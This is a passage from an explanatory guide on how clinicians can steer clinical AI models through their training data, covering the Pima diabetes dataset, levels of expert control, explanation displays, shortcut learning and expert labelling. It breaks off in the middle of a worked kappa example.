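# Data-centric steering of clinical AI by healthcare experts: how much control is realistic and what it requires

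## What a healthcare expert can change in a clinical model

Data-centric steering means changing what an AI model does by changing the data it learns from, rather than its algorithm or settings. In healthcare, doctors, nurses and other clinical professionals do the steering. Most of these healthcare experts have no training in machine learning. They may correct a wrong diagnosis in the records, remove an impossible measurement, or add data on types of patients the records lack. The work ranges from a single click to a team project, and a mistake may affect one patient or all later patients.

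### From patient records to a prediction

A clinical prediction model is a program that takes facts about a patient and returns an estimate, such as how likely she is to have diabetes. A learning algorithm derives the model's rules from data on past patients whose diagnoses doctors already know.

The *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, from the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, is a small dataset that has served as an example for decades. Smith, Everhart and colleagues (1988), in *Using the ADAP Learning Algorithm to Forecast the Onset of Diabetes Mellitus*, tried an early neural network on the records of Pima women living near Phoenix, Arizona, a population with a high rate of diabetes. The database has 768 records, one for each woman. Each record holds eight variables: number of pregnancies, blood glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test, diastolic blood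 pressure, skin fold thickness, insulin, body mass index (BMI), a score for family history, and age. A ninth column holds the label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. The label is "diabetic" for 268 women and "not diabetic" for the other 500. A woman is labelled diabetic if her two-hour glucose was at least 200 mg/dl at any survey examination, or if she was diagnosed during routine care.

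*Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology* (Hoebers, Wee and colleagues, 2024), a guide for clinicians, describes how developers usually divide the records into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. Many also use a third set to choose among versions of the model before the final test. Common splits between training and test sets are 80:20 and 75:25. The 1988 study used 75:25, with 576 women for training and 192 for testing. Developers keep the sets separate because a model can fit its training patients closely and still fail on new ones. If the data change, the developers must fit the model again. This retraining can alter predictions even for patients whose own records stayed the same.

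Three numbers usually describe the model's performance on the test set. Accuracy is the share of all patients it classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of diabetic patients it correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of non-diabetic patients it correctly identifies. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a model that classified every woman in the Pima records as non-diabetic would have an accuracy of 65% (500 of 768) and a specificity of 100%, but a sensitivity of zero.

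The 1988 model returned a number between 0 and 1 and classified anything above 0.448 as diabetic. At that cut-off, its sensitivity and specificity were both 76%. A lower cut-off would catch more diabetic women but also raise more false alarms. Whether to lower it is a clinical judgment that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary blood test.

### Ten invented patients

A much smaller example shows what a change to the data does. The ten patients below are fictitious.

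| Patient | Glucose (mg/dl) | BMI | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 24 | Not diabetic |
| B | 95 | 28 | Not diabetic |
| C | 104 | 27 | Not diabetic |
| D | 112 | 36 | Not diabetic |
| E | 121 | 29 | Not diabetic |
| F | 133 | 33 | Diabetic |
| G | 147 | 30 | Diabetic |
| H | 155 | 35 | Diabetic |
| I | 163 | 38 | Diabetic |
| J | 178 | 34 | Diabetic |

Suppose the learning algorithm picks one variable and one cut-off, and predicts "diabetic" for everyone whose value is at or above the cut-off. It tries every cut-off halfway between two neighbouring values and keeps the one that misclassifies the fewest training patients. A new patient, K, has a glucose of 130 and a BMI of 26.

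| Training data | Best rule | Training patients correct | Prediction for K |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | Glucose of 127 or more | 10 of 10 | Diabetic |
| F's label changed to "not diabetic" | Glucose of 140 or more | 10 of 10 | Not diabetic |
| Glucose column dropped | BMI of 29.5 or more | 9 of 10 | Not diabetic |

K's values are the same in all three rows. Changing F's label moves the cut-off from 127 to 140, which flips the prediction for every future patient in between. Both versions fit their training data perfectly, so only someone who knows patient F or can look up her tests can tell which label is right. Dropping glucose instead makes the model miss any diabetic patient who is slim.

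Real models combine many variables and learn from far more than ten patients, so a single label usually changes them much less. A labelling error that a clinic repeats every week can have a larger effect. *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2022) points out that errors also matter more in small datasets, because there are fewer records to offset them.

### Changing the data, the algorithm or a single answer

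Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, start from the standard formula for this kind of learning. In words and symbols it reads:

θ̂ = the θ in Θ with the smallest Σ L(x, y; θ), summed over all (x, y) in D

D is the dataset, here the ten rows, where x is a patient's variables and y is her label. L, the loss, is the penalty for a wrong prediction, here one point per patient. Θ is the set of rules the algorithm may choose from, here every cut-off on either variable, and θ̂ is the rule it chooses. A data scientist can act on an expert's objection by changing D, L or Θ. Suppose a doctor insists that a higher glucose must never lower the predicted risk. The data scientist could add or remove patients until the data show that pattern, add a penalty to L for rules that break it, or remove those rules from Θ.

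Data-centric steering changes the training data, D. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, use the term for improving a model through its training data with the help of users' feedback. They contrast it with model-centric approaches, which adjust the algorithm or its settings and so leave faults in the data uncorrected. Chen and colleagues count removing a variable as a change to Θ, while Bhattacharya and colleagues count it as work on the data. The second classification is more practical for healthcare experts, because they can delete a column without knowing how the algorithm works.

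A doctor who overrides the answer "diabetic" for K and treats her accordingly changes K's care but not the model, which will give the same answer for the next patient with the same values. A correction added to next month's training data may change later answers, but it does not help K today. *Humanwashing* (2026), which criticises loose talk of humans "in the loop", accepts that learning from feedback is a real loop but notes that such loops do not exist to provide oversight. A hospital that collects corrections for retraining therefore still needs someone with the power to reject an answer on the spot.

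### Five levels of control

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by who controls the learning. The software controls it in active learning, the software and the user work more closely together in interactive machine learning, and the human expert controls it in machine teaching. A clinical process needs a finer scale, because how thoroughly a change is checked should depend on how far a mistake could reach.

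| Level | What the expert does | What the expert must know | What one mistake can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flags or overrides one output | The patient, and what the output means | That patient |
| 2 | Supplies or corrects labels | The condition, and the exact definition of the label | After retraining, later patients who resemble the mislabelled one |
| 3 | Approves corrections that software proposes | What the correction does to the records, and whether it makes clinical sense | Potentially every later patient, since one approval can alter hundreds of records |
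| 4 | Removes, corrects or adds records and variables | Where the data came from, which values are possible, and whom the model will serve | Every later patient, above all those whose kind has vanished from the data |
| 5 | Builds and retrains a model | All of the above, plus how to set the goal and keep the test set separate | Every later patient, perhaps with no second person to notice |

A flag stays at level 1 only if the software does nothing further with it. If the software stores overrides and trains on them, each one becomes a label, and a hasty click can change how the model handles later cases. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) proposes a separate monitor that does not learn from the clinician's response and controls whether an update is applied or reversed. Before using the button, clinicians should know whether the software trains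 on their overrides and whether such a monitor is in place.

Labelling, at level 2, looks like ordinary clinical work. Chen and colleagues note that a radiologist can mark X-rays without knowing anything about the model. But the expert needs to know how the dataset defines the disease. The Pima label counts women as diabetic if their glucose reached 200 mg/dl or if they were diagnosed in routine care. A doctor who went by the glucose test alone could defensibly change some labels to "not diabetic", but the training set would then mix two definitions of the disease.

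At level 3, which Bhattacharya and colleagues call automated steering, the software looks for duplicates, outliers, missing values and imbalanced groups, and the expert accepts or declines the remedy. This saves a great deal of time. Jakubik and colleagues suggest that software preselect the images whose labels look wrong, so that a physician reviews only those. But an expert who accepts a remedy may be vouching for data that don't come from real patients. For example, a common remedy for a dataset with 500 healthy women and 268 diabetic women is to generate synthetic diabetic patients.

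Level 4 includes what the same researchers call manual steering. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes software in which experts switch variables on or off and set upper and lower limits for each one. The team later compared manual with automated steering in a user study. A lower limit on BMI removes zeros. An upper limit of 45, set to remove extreme values, would also remove severely obese patients and leave the model with no data on them. Jakubik and colleagues distinguish outliers, which should be removed, from edge cases, which are rare but real and may need more examples in the data. They also distinguish refining existing data from extending it with new patients, variables or labels. Extending the data requires collecting new information, which a settings screen cannot do alone.

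Level 5 used to require programming. Code-free platforms, which train a model from uploaded and labelled data, removed much of that barrier, and coding agents have lowered it further. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which a clinician describes the desired model in ordinary language. A coding agent turns the request into a structured specification for the clinician to check, then writes the code and trains the model. It keeps a change to the code only if the change improves a score fixed in advance, and it has no access to the test set. The clinician must still do the hard part of the specification. A dermatologist who asks for a melanoma detector that misses nobody, for instance, must also decide how many harmless moles they are willing to remove.

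The scale also applies to language models, although experts there work more often with instructions, example answers and scoring criteria than with rows in a table.

### Where the idea came from

For a long time, experts had little direct access to any of this. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for biochemists. When the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together, the specialists went away to adjust the settings, and then everyone met again to look at the result.

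*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) introduced a faster method. Its Crayons tool let people without a technical background teach a program to pick out part of an image, such as a hand, by painting over some of its pixels. The program showed its result immediately, and the user painted over the mistakes. Each brushstroke supplied new labels, so users were already steering the program through data. But they could not see why it made mistakes. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) addressed this with a prototype that sorted email and showed the words behind each decision. Users could add words or change how much a word counted. The paper also recommends making every correction reversible, because users can make predictions worse.

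Bhattacharya and colleagues class this work as model-centric because changing the weight of a word changes the model. The emphasis on data came with a broader shift in the field, which the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng promoted as data-centric AI. Jakubik and colleagues describe its principle as holding the model fixed and improving the data, with the aim of getting more appropriate data rather than simply more. They see the model-centric and data-centric approaches as complementary. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, 2023) surveys the methods, including those for maintaining data over time. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) argues for the approach in medicine, where an unreliable prediction can harm a patient.

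### Why clinical knowledge matters

A healthcare expert can recognize values that cannot be real, such as some of the zeros in the Pima records. The official description of the records states that no values are missing, but R Documentation's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, which accompanies a later copy of the data, notes "physical impossibilities" such as a blood pressure or a BMI of 0. Someone had evidently entered zero where there was no measurement. The corrected copy marks zeros as missing for glucose, blood pressure, skin fold, insulin and BMI, but keeps them for pregnancies, where zero is a possible value. A learning algorithm given the original data would treat both kinds of zero as the same number. Any careful data scientist would also catch a blood pressure of 0. Clinical experience matters more when a value is possible in general but makes no sense for the patient in question.

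Experts also know which patients a dataset leaves out. The Pima file contains only Pima women aged 21 or over. *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians* criticises studies that train models on these data and overlook how much diabetes prevalence differs between populations. At the 35% prevalence in the Pima file, about 63 of every 100 women flagged by a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 76%, like the one from 1988, have diabetes. In a clinic where the prevalence is 10%, the figure drops to about 26, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A nurse who works in that clinic knows that its patients are different, but cleaning the existing 768 records will not add those patients to the data.

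## Finding out what is wrong with a model before changing it

A nurse may notice that a model raises too many false alarms for older patients. Before she can correct the data, she has to find out what in the data causes this. Developers offer several kinds of displays, called explanations, to help with this. In studies, these displays have helped healthcare experts improve a model when that was their task, but they have done little to help clinicians notice that a model was biased.

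### What the displays show and hide

Data-centric explanations describe the training data, while model-centric explanations describe which variables or rules drive the predictions. Either kind can cover all patients or just one. The dashboard in *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), built for a diabetes model, includes the most common displays for tables of patient records.

Variable importance ranks the variables by how much they contribute to the predictions. The dashboard calculates it with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the variables. The ranking can reveal a variable that the model should not use. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Staff presumably call a priest when they already expect a death, and the predictions would go wrong if visiting habits changed.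 But the ranking does not reveal wrong labels. For the ten invented patients, the model uses only glucose, so glucose ranks first whether patient F's label is right or wrong.

Decision rules are conditions such as "glucose of 127 or more". With them, a diabetes specialist could see that changing F's label moves the cut-off to 140 and judge which cut-off is more plausible. But for complex models, the software derives the rules from a simpler model that approximates the real one. A rule can then look sensible even though the real model makes different predictions for some patients.

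A distribution chart shows how many patients have each value of a variable. The impossible zeros in the Pima records appear as a spike at the edge. One healthcare expert who saw them told the EXMOS team that the fault probably lay in the system, not the patients. But charts of single variables don't show implausible combinations. Eight pregnancies and an age of 21 are each possible, but a record of a 21-year-old with eight pregnancies is probably a data-entry error.

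A data-quality score combines checks for outliers, duplicates, imbalanced groups and similar problems into one number. The dashboard rates a score above 80 as good and one below 50 as poor. A poor rating is a reason to look closer, but the score doesn't measure whether the data are fit for clinical use. A dataset with equal numbers of diabetic and non-diabetic Pima women might score well even though it contains no men. An imbalance between sick and healthy patients also lowers the score, even when the disease is rare.

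For images, the usual display is a heat map, which colours the regions that contributed most to the model's answer. It doesn't show which feature of a region affected the answer. A bright spot over the ribs could reflect a fracture, low bone density or a mark left by the X-ray machine.

Heat maps also often highlight the wrong place. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on chest X-rays from one US hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the better model's heat map fell inside the correct area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

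The team then checked whether a sensible-looking heat map indicated a correct answer. Software measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the model's own confidence improved the AUC for detecting errors by at most 0.011. (AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) In Hanoi, 56.6% of the better model's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by heat map slightly raised the error rate. No clinician looked at the maps, so the test doesn't show whether a radiologist would notice something the software missed.

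### Improving a diabetes model in 15 minutes

The EXMOS team tested its dashboard with 92 healthcare experts who volunteered through the Faculty of Health Sciences at the University of Maribor in Slovenia. They were nurses, healthcare assistants, paramedics and trainees with experience of diabetes care. The team randomly assigned each of them one of three versions of the dashboard: data-centric displays only, model-centric displays only, or a hybrid with both.

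The model, trained on the Pima records, started with an accuracy of 80% on the test set. Participants had 15 minutes to raise it. They could use both manual and automated steering, retrain as often as they liked and keep the version with the highest accuracy. The researchers excluded 22 people who did not finish the task or the questionnaires. That left 25 in the data-centric group, 27 in the model-centric group and 18 in the hybrid group.

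In the hybrid group, 16 of 18 people (88.8%) improved the model, and the group's final accuracy was significantly higher than that of either other group. The paper reports that 59.25% of the data-centric group and 40% of the model-centric group succeeded, but these percentages do not match its group sizes of 25 and 27, because they would mean 14.8 and 10.8 people. Swapping the group sizes gives whole numbers, 16 of 27 and 10 of 25, so the paper probably swapped either the sizes or the percentages. Swapped sizes seem more likely, because the data-centric group also did better on the paper's other measures. The difference in final accuracy between these two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.102), so the study is weak evidence that data-centric displays are better than model-centric ones.

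Bhattacharya and colleagues also counted the share of attempts that raised accuracy above its starting value:

| Displays | Successful attempts, manual steering | Successful attempts, automated steering |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centric only | 64% | 43% |
| Model-centric only | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 75% | 59% |

Manual steering did better in every group, but participants chose freely between the two methods, so this was not a fair comparison. The team ran a fair one only in its 2025 study.

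The hybrid group, which had both kinds of display, got better results but reported a significantly higher workload. It did not score higher on a test of understanding of the system, and the groups did not differ in how much they trusted it. The study counted gains in accuracy rather than faults correctly identified, so an expert who recognized the false zeros and one who moved the sliders until accuracy rose would both count as successes. Some of the gains may also be due to chance.

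In interviews with another 30 healthcare experts, ten for each version, nineteen said that seeing the problems in the data was important for understanding and trusting the system. Sixteen found model-centric displays insufficient on their own. They already had a view on which variables matter in diabetes, and they could not act on a percentage from the software. One participant saw that accuracy had risen and that the displays had changed, but could not tell why. Eleven wanted explanations for individual patients, and seven wanted to know how the data had been collected. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies*, therefore recommend describing the data collection on the first screen and adding filters for patient groups.

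The study has some important limits. Of the 70 participants, 63 were under 30, and all came through the same faculty. Everyone had explanations, so we don't know how many people would have improved the model with the controls alone. The exclusions may also have favoured the hybrid group. If the 92 volunteers were split evenly, each group started with about 31 people, and the hybrid group lost about 13 while the others lost only four to six each. Those who stayed with the busier dashboard may have been unusually persistent.

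### Whether clinicians notice a biased model

The EXMOS participants' task was to improve a model, whereas clinicians on a ward are treating patients and usually have no particular reason to suspect the software. Regulators and developers have hoped that explanations would still alert clinicians to problems with it.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged, with and without AI, why patients had acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw heat maps.

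The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which should have revealed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for a benefit of up to about 7 points from the heat maps, but even that would not have made up the full loss.

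Later studies have used different designs to address the question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a system with risk curves and ranked risk factors. Overall, the clinicians felt more confident with the system, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as without it. Senior clinicians questioned its evidence more actively than junior ones.

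Showing users more material can even make them worse at judging a model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports a crowdsourced experiment in which padded explanations led participants to support a discriminatory model. However, the participants were not clinicians.

The best evidence for heat maps comes from a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 points more accurate with AI and heat maps than with AI alone. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, which cites the study, nevertheless accepts that heat maps cannot reliably reveal when a model depends on a misleading pattern. These findings are compatible because a bright spot on the lung shows a radiologist where to check for a lesion, while one on the bones of an 80-year-old is useful only to someone who already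 suspects that the model is estimating age.

Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced clinicians too, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so these figures may not carry over to a real clinic. Even so, a hospital should not assume that its senior staff will catch a faulty model during their normal work.

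A hospital can test whether its clinicians notice when a model's explanation does not fit the case. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations for insulin doses in ten cases without telling the physicians. A hospital could do the same with past cases. If its clinicians are as satisfied with the shuffled explanations as with the real ones, showing explanations is not working as a safeguard.

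### Shortcuts that no expert can see

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in a particular dataset but has no sound clinical link to it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several that a clinician could spot in an image, including a surgeon's skin markings, chest drains and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain to detect the condition will do well on patients who have already been treated but may miss those who still need treatment.

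Other shortcuts are invisible. The same paper cites research in which models predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although experts could see no sign of it. This shows that the images contain information about race that a diagnostic model could use, not that every model uses it. But in earlier work, the paper's team found that models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans did rely on traces of sex and race. A radiologist cannot find such a shortcut by looking harder at the scan, and a heat map would only highlight tissue that looks normal.

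An expert can see a model's effect on patients. If it misses more cases in one group than in another, something is wrong even if nobody can find the cause in the image. But this check depends on correct labels. Jenna Wiens, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on this data may learn that women are at low risk. If the test set contains the same missed diagnoses, the model's answers for women will look correct. Finding the error would require more reliable diagnoses, such as those from a fresh review of the women's echocardiograms.

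Once someone suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, an engineer can test this by changing only that cue. *From What to How* (2025) did this with a skin cancer model that seemed to react to red tones in the image, and found that the colour did influence the diagnosis. When the researchers altered the red colouring, the model recognized 59.9% of melanomas instead of 80.5%, but correctly classified 82.8% of other lesions instead of 68.1%. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a similar test for the ink that dermatologists use to mark suspicious spots. The researchers added purple dots to artificial images of light and dark skin and compared the model's malignancy scores with and without them.

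Engineers can also check for several cues at once. *ICON decomposition* (2026) audits a skin cancer model for nine, including rulers and bandages. Someone has to list the cues and mark which images contain each one, and clinicians can help with this. A dermatologist knows, for example, that colleagues tend to put a ruler next to a lesion that worries them. The audit will miss any cue that isn't on the list.

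### Correcting where an image model looks

If a heat map shows a model looking in the wrong place, a physician could in principle mark the right one. Shi, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MEDebiaser*, built a system for this. It ranks the images that most need attention, and the physician draws an outline around the area that matters for each finding. The software then trains the model further with a two-part penalty:

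total loss = prediction loss + w × average of (heat map − physician's outline)²

The first part of the loss function penalizes wrong diagnoses. The second part penalizes heat maps that do not match the outline, and the weight w depends on how common the finding is. The physician adds only data, but engineers had to change the loss function before those data could have this effect.

In a first test, physicians outlined 100 chest X-rays, with a focus on pleural thickening, a rare finding that the model handled badly. AUC rose from 0.613 to 0.675. Further training on the same images without the outlines left it at 0.613, so the outlines contributed to the gain. With 100 randomly chosen images, AUC reached only 0.631, which suggests that physicians should concentrate on the finding the model handles badly. But the improved model was still poor. It found 37.5% of the cases, and only 16% of its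 positive findings were correct.

A second test paired six ear, nose and throat physicians with six engineers. Each pair worked on one finding in a set of 3,084 ear images. The physicians made 18 to 49 annotations over three to five rounds of training, which took them 6 to 19 minutes, excluding computing time. They found the system easy to use and rated its help with rare findings at 5.67 out of 7. The engineers rated it at 4.83, and two pointed out that the performance figures had barely changed.

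The engineers' view deserves more weight here. Physicians saw the heat maps move closer to the right areas, but the software had trained the model to produce such maps, so the maps could improve even if the diagnoses did not. Without a control group, the user study does not show whether the pairs would have done as well working as usual. Shi and colleagues also want engineers to check every new version on separate data before wider use.

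*Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting specialists edit a model's written explanations. The paper's Rhino-Cyt system sorts nasal cells into nine types and gives a written reason for each answer. The specialist can correct the cell type, the reason or both, and the system uses the corrections for retraining. For a neural network, the system would first have to turn an edited sentence into new training examples. A plausible explanation may also have little to do with how the network reached its answer. The paper presents a design without a user study or performance results, so it does not yet show that editing explanations improves a model.

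### A procedure that starts from the errors

These studies suggest looking at patients first and displays second. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) similarly found that clinicians wanted evidence they could compare with their own judgment. For a model that estimates the risk of cerebral palsy from video, this included the parts of the video behind a high score. The developers had expected questions about the model's inner workings.

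The following suggested steps build on these findings but have not been tested as a protocol. The healthcare expert needs a data scientist for the first, third and fifth.

1. Get a list of wrongly predicted patients, with missed cases and false alarms kept apart. Take them from outside both the training set and the final test set. Mix in some correct predictions and hide which are which, since a reviewer who knows that an answer is wrong will usually find a reason for it.

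2. Read the full records, not just the model's variables. For each patient, note whether the label is wrong, a value is wrong, an important fact is missing from the variables, or the training set has few similar patients. Check the definition of the label before calling one wrong. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, includes this definition among seven questions to ask about any clinical AI tool.

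3. Compare sensitivity and specificity by sex, age, ethnicity, hospital and device, and write the number of patients next to each figure. If a model finds 13 of 17 diabetic women over 50, its sensitivity is 76%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 93%. A large gap may also have a cause outside the training data. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their better model to Stanford, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although it still ranked patients well. The old cut-off no longer suited the new hospital, and no amount of data cleaning would have fixed that.

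4. Use the displays to follow up a specific suspicion. If the model fails on older women, look at the distribution of their values and at how many of them the training set contains. Then check the variable ranking for anything that merely stands in for age.

5. Test the suspected cause. Change the cue in a copy of the images or records, leave everything else as it is, and see whether the predictions move.

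6. Write down the fault, the evidence for it and the number of patients it affects before anyone touches the data. If the cause is still unclear, collect more of the cases that went wrong. Deleting or relabelling patients on a hunch may hide the errors without curing them.

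## Labelling cases and settling disagreements between experts

If a review of the model's errors points to wrong labels, experts have to relabel those cases or label new ones. Experts often disagree about the same patients, and how the team handles those disagreements affects what the model learns. The team should first decide what the label means, write instructions and try them on a small batch. Several experts then label the cases independently, and the team measures their agreement, settles disputes and records what remains uncertain.

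### Choosing what the label stands for

A model can predict its label accurately and still misdirect care if the label measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a well-known case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm predicted health care costs as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

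More accurate cost predictions would not have solved the problem, because the algorithm predicted cost equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out. The finding covers one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, and Obermeyer's team later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

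A team can compare possible labels before it commits to one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* compared three labels (active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) in a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of its data, and found that a sample of this size was enough to identify the least biased one. Clinicians can help by asking which patients would get the wrong label for reasons unrelated to their illness, such as living far from a clinic.

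Some labels exist only for certain patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms. If a hospital confirms the diagnosis only in patients whom doctors send for further tests, the model learns from patients a doctor was already concerned about. A pattern that looks predictive among them may not hold for everyone who arrives with chest pain.

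A familiar label can have two meanings, depending on whether it comes from an image or a written report. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the patients' histories, and separately labelled the written reports without seeing the images. Of 794 findings marked positive on the images, 469 (59%) were negative in the reports. Of 618 marked positive in the reports, 245 (40%) were negative on the images. The radiologists who wrote the reports knew why the patient had come in, which helped them decide whether a pale area was, for example, an infection.

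The difference also affected which model looked best. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the team ranked fine-tuned models once by the image labels and once by the report labels. The two rankings were barely correlated (0.21). A team building a model should therefore decide before labelling starts whether the model is meant to describe what is visible or to reach a diagnosis.

### Writing instructions and trying them out

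Experts may read a label's definition differently despite their clinical training. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) surveyed 298 professional annotators and found that poor instructions were the most common cause of problems, ahead of lapses in concentration (50%) and poor input data (45%).

Good instructions define the label and specify what information the labeller may use and what point in time the label refers to. They include borderline examples and specify what to do when the record lacks enough information. Splitting a broad judgment into smaller ones also helps. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three raters judged colour, cloudiness and residue separately before deciding whether a patient was ready for a colonoscopy. Even so, all three agreed on only 480 of 1,018 images (47.2%).

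Instructions may also have to cover how labellers view the images. The experts in *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis* agreed on criteria in advance but still marked some eyes differently. In one very short-sighted eye, the standard colour image had too little contrast to judge the nerve fibre layer, but a contrast-adjusted version showed that the layer had thinned. If only some labellers adjust the contrast, they will disagree even if they all know the criteria well.

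A pilot can reveal such problems while they are still easy to fix. The experts label perhaps 30 to 50 cases, compare their answers and rewrite the unclear instructions. They then try the new version on different cases, since they will remember the first ones.

In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) started with a pilot that was too large. They asked clinicians to read 300 intensive-care notes and judge whether the writer thought the patient was improving or deteriorating. The work proved so hard that these notes became the final dataset. All five labellers agreed on only 32 notes, and at least four agreed on 110. The labellers took eight weeks on average, so at the same pace each of them would have finished a pilot of 30 notes in less than a week.

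### Who should label, and what it costs

Years of experience are a poor guide to who will label well. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) asked 481 German health professionals whether 30 photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, which is skin softened by prolonged moisture. Those with a formal qualification in wound care or dermatology were right 85% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the others. Years of work experience made no difference once the researchers accounted for qualification and self-confidence.

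The way the researchers chose the images may partly explain the gap. Wound experts with the same kind of qualification had set the correct answers, and the study used only images on which they all agreed, so the wounds were clearer than many that a nurse sees in practice. Still, the result suggests choosing labellers by their training in the specific task and giving each candidate a short test.

The hours add up quickly. If three experts each label 2,000 cases at two minutes per case, the work takes:

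2,000 × 3 × 2 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours

Each expert needs about 67 hours, or more than 13 weeks at an hour every working day. It takes less time to have two experts label everything and bring in the third only for disputes. If the first two disagree on 20% of cases, the three experts' combined time falls to about 147 hours. But nobody rechecks cases where the first two made the same mistake.

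These figures leave out recruitment, training and the time spent settling disputes. Nagoor and colleagues recruited 15 clinicians over two years, and ten quit. The researchers blame the difficulty of labelling 300 notes and completing the training required to access the data. The labelling took about 15 months in all. Rules written as code can label far more cases, but clinicians still have to check a sample of the results.

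### Measuring agreement

The experts should label without seeing each other's answers, or the team cannot tell how far they really agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they give the same label. But two doctors who both say "no" to most patients will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

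Suppose two doctors each judge whether 100 patients have a disease. They both say yes to 20 patients and no to 60, and disagree on the other 20. If the disputed cases split evenly, the results look like this:

| | Doctor B: yes | Doctor B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: yes** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Doctor A: no** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

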